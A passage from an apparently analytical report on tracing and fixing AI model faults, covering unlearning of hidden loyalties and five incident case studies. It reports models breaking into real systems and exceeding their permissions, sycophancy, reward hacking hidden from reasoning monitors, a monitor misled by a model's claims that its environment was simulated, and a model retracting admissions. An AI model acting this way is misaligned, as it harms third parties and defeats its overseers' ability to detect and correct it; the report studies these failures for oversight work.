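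Filtering also seems to work less well for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that specific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a general tendency such as toxicity can emerge without such documents. A loyalty to Vale may be more like knowledge, since a model is unlikely to start working for a particular senator without data that points to him.

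The closest test on dispositions had an encouraging result. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters. One, called Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models showed neither habit. But when the researchers fine-tuned them to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began urging users to let their friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the character's second habit, which the fine-tuning had not targeted, appeared in 23% to 93% of replies.

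Hahm and colleagues then used NPO to unlearn the second habit before the fine-tuning that would have brought it out. After the fine-tuning, the habit did not appear in any replies for any of the three characters. This repair depends entirely on attribution, because the defender had to know about a habit that the model had never shown.

The test was also fairly gentle, because the later fine-tuning targeted the related habit and nobody tried to retrain the removed one directly. Xu and colleagues found that knowledge suppressed with NPO often came back under direct retraining. Hahm and colleagues had also added the habits by fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger unlearned birthdays that a model had learned in fine-tuning, two of three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, close to the 31% accuracy of a model that had never been taught the birthdays.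 If the same holds for loyalties, one planted in fine-tuning would be easier to erase than one planted in pretraining.

No published experiment seems to have removed a loyalty to a principal and then tried to bring it back. Deeb and Roger's design would need changes to test this, because it relies on facts like random birthdays, which a model can't infer from one another. A model retrained to favour Vale in some situations will probably favour him in new ones, even if it had never been loyal before. The tester would need to give the same retraining to a model that was never loyal and compare how fast the two learn. The limited-parameter fine-tuning test described earlier already makes this comparison to detect hidden behaviours, so it might also show whether a repair had worked.

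The Phantom Transfer attack described earlier passed a preference from teacher to student during distillation, through answers that looked innocent. A student might therefore inherit a loyalty that its teacher never expresses. Nobody had tried to unlearn the teacher's preference before the attack, and it is still untested whether unlearning would stop a loyalty from passing to the student in this way.

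## Incidents in deployed systems: from symptom to cause to fix

A company that finds a fault in its own product can't check its diagnosis against a known cause, as researchers can when they planted the fault themselves. But it has records that most auditors in the experiments lacked, such as its prompt history, transcripts of what the model did, and the training runs. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much companies could work out from such records.

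| Incident | Who noticed | Cause, and the evidence for it | What the company changed | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users (April 2025) | Some testers, then users | Probably a mix of training changes, judging by what OpenAI had altered | The prompt, then back to the old model | OpenAI reported too soon to tell |
| Grok brings up South Africa (May 2025) | Users | An unauthorised change to the prompt, which xAI traced | Back to the old prompt, with stricter review | A different fault in the bot's set-up followed in July |
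| Grok looks up Elon Musk's views (July 2025) | Users | The model looked to its owner for an opinion, according to xAI | The prompt | Exaggerated praise of Musk in November, perhaps unrelated |
| Claude models break into real systems (disclosed July to September 2026) | Anthropic, from old transcripts | A misconfigured test plus biased, reckless reasoning, shown by replaying transcripts | Isolation, monitoring and training | Less often in simulations, but still in about a third of runs |
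| A Google model hides its shortcuts (October 2026) | Google | A penalty on the model's written reasoning, shown by a comparison run | Google does not penalise the reasoning | Not in the comparison run |

The Google case happened in a small training run that was not part of any product, so it is not strictly an incident in a deployed system.

### Undoing a change before explaining it

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which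 took about 24 hours.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but they could not say what was wrong, and their warning was too vague to stop the release. The automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the release process had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI explained the sycophancy after fixing it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, an explanation that Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". On 2 May it gave more detail, in what it called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by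 itself, so confirming the cause would mean training models with different combinations of the changes, and five changes, for example, can be combined in 32 ways.

The rollback needed none of this. It also restored the old behaviour on every input, including those nobody has thought of testing, which the removal and unlearning experiments could not guarantee. But users lost the update's improvements and got back any faults the old version had. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. A rollback also doesn't stop the next update from bringing the fault back, so OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

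xAI's chatbot Grok was even easier to repair. On 14 May 2025 it spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, in reply to questions that had nothing to do with the subject. Users noticed, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported. xAI traced the claims to a change that someone had made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. In a statement carried by IT-Online, it said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". TechCentral (2025) reported that xAI had reversed it.

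In this case the company traced the problem to one line of text and fixed it by changing that line. The fix addressed only that line, and in July the same bot posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI traced those messages to an update to code upstream of the model.

### Who introduced a behaviour, and whom does it serve?

xAI established what text had changed and when, but it did not name the person responsible, as Neowin noted. It did say that the change had bypassed its code review. The public therefore knows where the behaviour came from in the technical sense and very little about its purpose. DiResta called for audit trails and for companies to disclose when they adjust a model's behaviour by hand. She welcomed xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts but warned that it could turn out to be "transparency theater".

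In the second Grok case, the behaviour obviously favoured Elon Musk, who owns xAI, but perhaps nobody intended it. In July 2025, users who asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on disputed subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, could see it searching for Musk's posts before it answered. xAI explained in a post on X that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had built it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this.

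If that explanation is right, the model favoured Musk's views although nobody had trained it to, so it had no secret loyalty. An auditor who saw only the searches could easily conclude that it did. A useful control would be to tell the model that a different company, with a different owner, had built it. If it then searched for the new owner's posts, it would be deferring to whoever owns it, but if it still searched for Musk's, its behaviour would look more like loyalty to him.

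The repair was also weaker than a rollback. Grok 4 was a new model, so xAI had no earlier version to restore. An instruction in the prompt, like the run-time suppression described earlier, leaves the tendency in the weights. In November 2025, users got a later version to give absurd praise of Musk's intelligence and fitness. Musk blamed manipulative prompts, and it isn't clear whether the two episodes were related.

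### One symptom, several causes

Anthropic carried out the most thorough public investigation of model misbehaviour after four of its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

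Finding the incidents took longer than explaining them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents of its own, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to the company's September assessment, that search had missed some transcripts, including one with a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as serious. The audits before release had given no warning. They were similar to the one that had distinguished deliberately trained saboteurs from benign models.

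In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could reach was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their stated beliefs. A separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute and mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is also evidence against the July explanation. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain those actions.

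To find out what drove the models, Anthropic replayed the transcripts. Researchers stopped a run just before a harmful step, edited the information in front of the model, and let it continue many times. If *P* is the share of replays in which the model goes ahead, the effect of an edit is

*P*(goes ahead | edited transcript) − *P*(goes ahead | original transcript).

They did this for two models that had misbehaved in similar ways. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting an account.

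| Model | Edit to the transcript | Share of replays in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system is on the public internet | 0%, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | 67% |
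| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With the technical signs present, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real and assumed it was allowed to attack. The two models therefore needed different corrections, and nobody could have known this from the break-ins alone.

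Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. So it was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the long task led it to interpret the same evidence differently. Part of the cause seems to be a tendency to continue what it was already doing. When a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing in the model's context, it stopped in 90% of replays, but when the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in 40%.

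These experiments are an imperfect substitute for the original runs. In the longer replays, another Claude model wrote the computer systems' responses, and every replay began with a history of misbehaviour that might have encouraged more. We still learn far more from them than from asking the model. When researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was carrying on after admitting that it might be doing real harm, it took back the admission in 56% of cases.

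### Did reading the activations help?

Anthropic had full white-box access and used two tools to look for beliefs the models had not stated. One generates a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to represent. The other measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description included some sign that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text did not. The second tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

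Anthropic considers this weak evidence. The first tool can produce made-up details, and some of its most striking descriptions have an innocent explanation. For example, it described the model as building a justification for continuing when the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been summarising the text. Anthropic's researchers trust the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, partly because they have more experience interpreting these.

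No company in the five cases found the cause by reading model internals. xAI traced one incident to a changed prompt, OpenAI inferred the cause of another from its list of training changes, and Anthropic and Google relied mainly on transcripts and comparisons between runs. This is only weak evidence against interpretability, because only Anthropic is known to have tried it. But the cases do suggest that an outside auditor who has a model's weights but not the company's records lacks the evidence that has been most useful so far.

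### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

For a fault in the weights, "where did it come from?" often means "which training examples taught it?" Training-data attribution tries to answer that. The influence of an example *z* on a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is the amount by which the reply becomes less likely if the developer trains the model again without *z*:

*I*(*z*) = log *P*(*y* | *x*; trained on everything) − log *P*(*y* | *x*; trained without *z*).

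If the model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.20, and the model trained without *z* gives it with probability 0.05, the influence is log 4, or about 1.4. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every example, so researchers estimate the result from gradients:

*I*(*z*) ≈ (1/*n*) *g*<sub>*y*</sub>ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*<sub>*z*</sub>.

Here *n* is the number of examples, *g*<sub>*y*</sub> and *g*<sub>*z*</sub> are the directions of weight change that make the reply and the example, respectively, less likely, and *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. An example scores highly if learning it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the reply more likely.

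However, testing training examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. If a contractor slips 300 similar conversations about Senator Vale into the data, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other 299 have the same effect. An auditor who tested them only individually might dismiss them all, whereas removing the whole batch would show its effect.

Recent results from companies concern such larger units. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. An engineer then knows which stages to search, but not which examples are responsible.

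Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks designed to teach restraint, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that they were impossible. The other was trained without these tasks and with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. After the incidents, the company went back to a checkpoint from midway through training and compared the released model with a new one trained from the same checkpoint on a wider range of restraint tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the new model 2.8.

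This is good evidence that the tasks reduce biased reasoning, and Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. But it doesn't show why the model learned to reason that way. Anthropic searched the training records and found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic raises the possibility that a model trained mostly in simulations learns to assume it is always in one.

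### A partial repair without a diagnosis

By the time Anthropic understood the incidents, it had newer models that behaved better. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate test, Mythos 5 tried to get out of a closed environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

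Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained these models. The improvement seems to have come from training changes made for other reasons, so those changes partly fixed the fault before anyone had properly detected or explained it. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that fixing a fault is the last and hardest stage.

This is only a partial fix, though. A third of runs is a lot, even with an automated tester trying to provoke the behaviour. Opus 5 also did worse than the original model at one point in the replayed transcripts. The newer models did serious harm only when they concluded that the situation was simulated, and in these tests they were right. The tests don't show how they would behave on the real internet if they wrongly reached the same conclusion.

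A rollback would not have solved the problem. Most of Anthropic's earlier models did severe harm less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, but they showed more biased reasoning. Rollback works when a particular change introduced the fault and a good version exists from just before it, as with GPT-4o, but not when the fault has been present to some degree for several generations of models.

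### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. Training can spoil this evidence, as in a case at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

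Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose in line with those signs, to 1,260. The shortcuts it mentioned would fall only slightly, from 888 to 801, while those it did not mention would rise from 112 to 459. A developer who counted hacking-related words would think the problem had more than halved, when in fact the model was taking more shortcuts and the word count had become worse at detecting them.

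In a comparable run at Google, whatever set the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, and the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

As with the adversarial training of sleeper agents, an attempt to fix the misbehaviour made it harder to detect. Neither of the two claims allows for a later stage affecting an earlier one in this way.

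Reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any such penalty. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript of the PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat its actions as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor caught an internal research model only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor would have missed that incident from the actions alone. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

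### Which incidents get published

Somebody noticed each of these five faults. Published incidents can't show how often faults go unnoticed, and they can give a badly distorted picture of what faults are like. Suppose companies' models have 100 conspicuous faults and 100 subtle ones, and people notice and publish 80% of the conspicuous faults and 5% of the subtle ones. The public record will then contain 80 conspicuous faults and 5 subtle ones, so 94% of published faults will be conspicuous, although only half of all the faults are.

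This bias also makes repair look easier. Users tend to notice and complain when a model changes overnight, and a company can undo such a change by restoring the earlier version. A model that had always leaned slightly towards Senator Vale would prompt no such complaints and have no earlier version to restore, and if its loyalty worked as intended, it would not be on the list.

Companies also choose what to disclose and how to explain it. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken the safety arguments that developers write about their own systems. Their outside review of DeepMind's argument raised new concerns that affected the argument's scope. The same biases and incentives probably weaken explanations of incidents, and speed makes the problem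 worse. Anthropic attributed its mistaken July explanation partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

The best remedy for the first bias is to search every transcript, not just those that drew complaints. Anthropic's larger scan came close, although it would have missed anything that left no sign of internet access or that Claude misjudged. To address the second bias, the company has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
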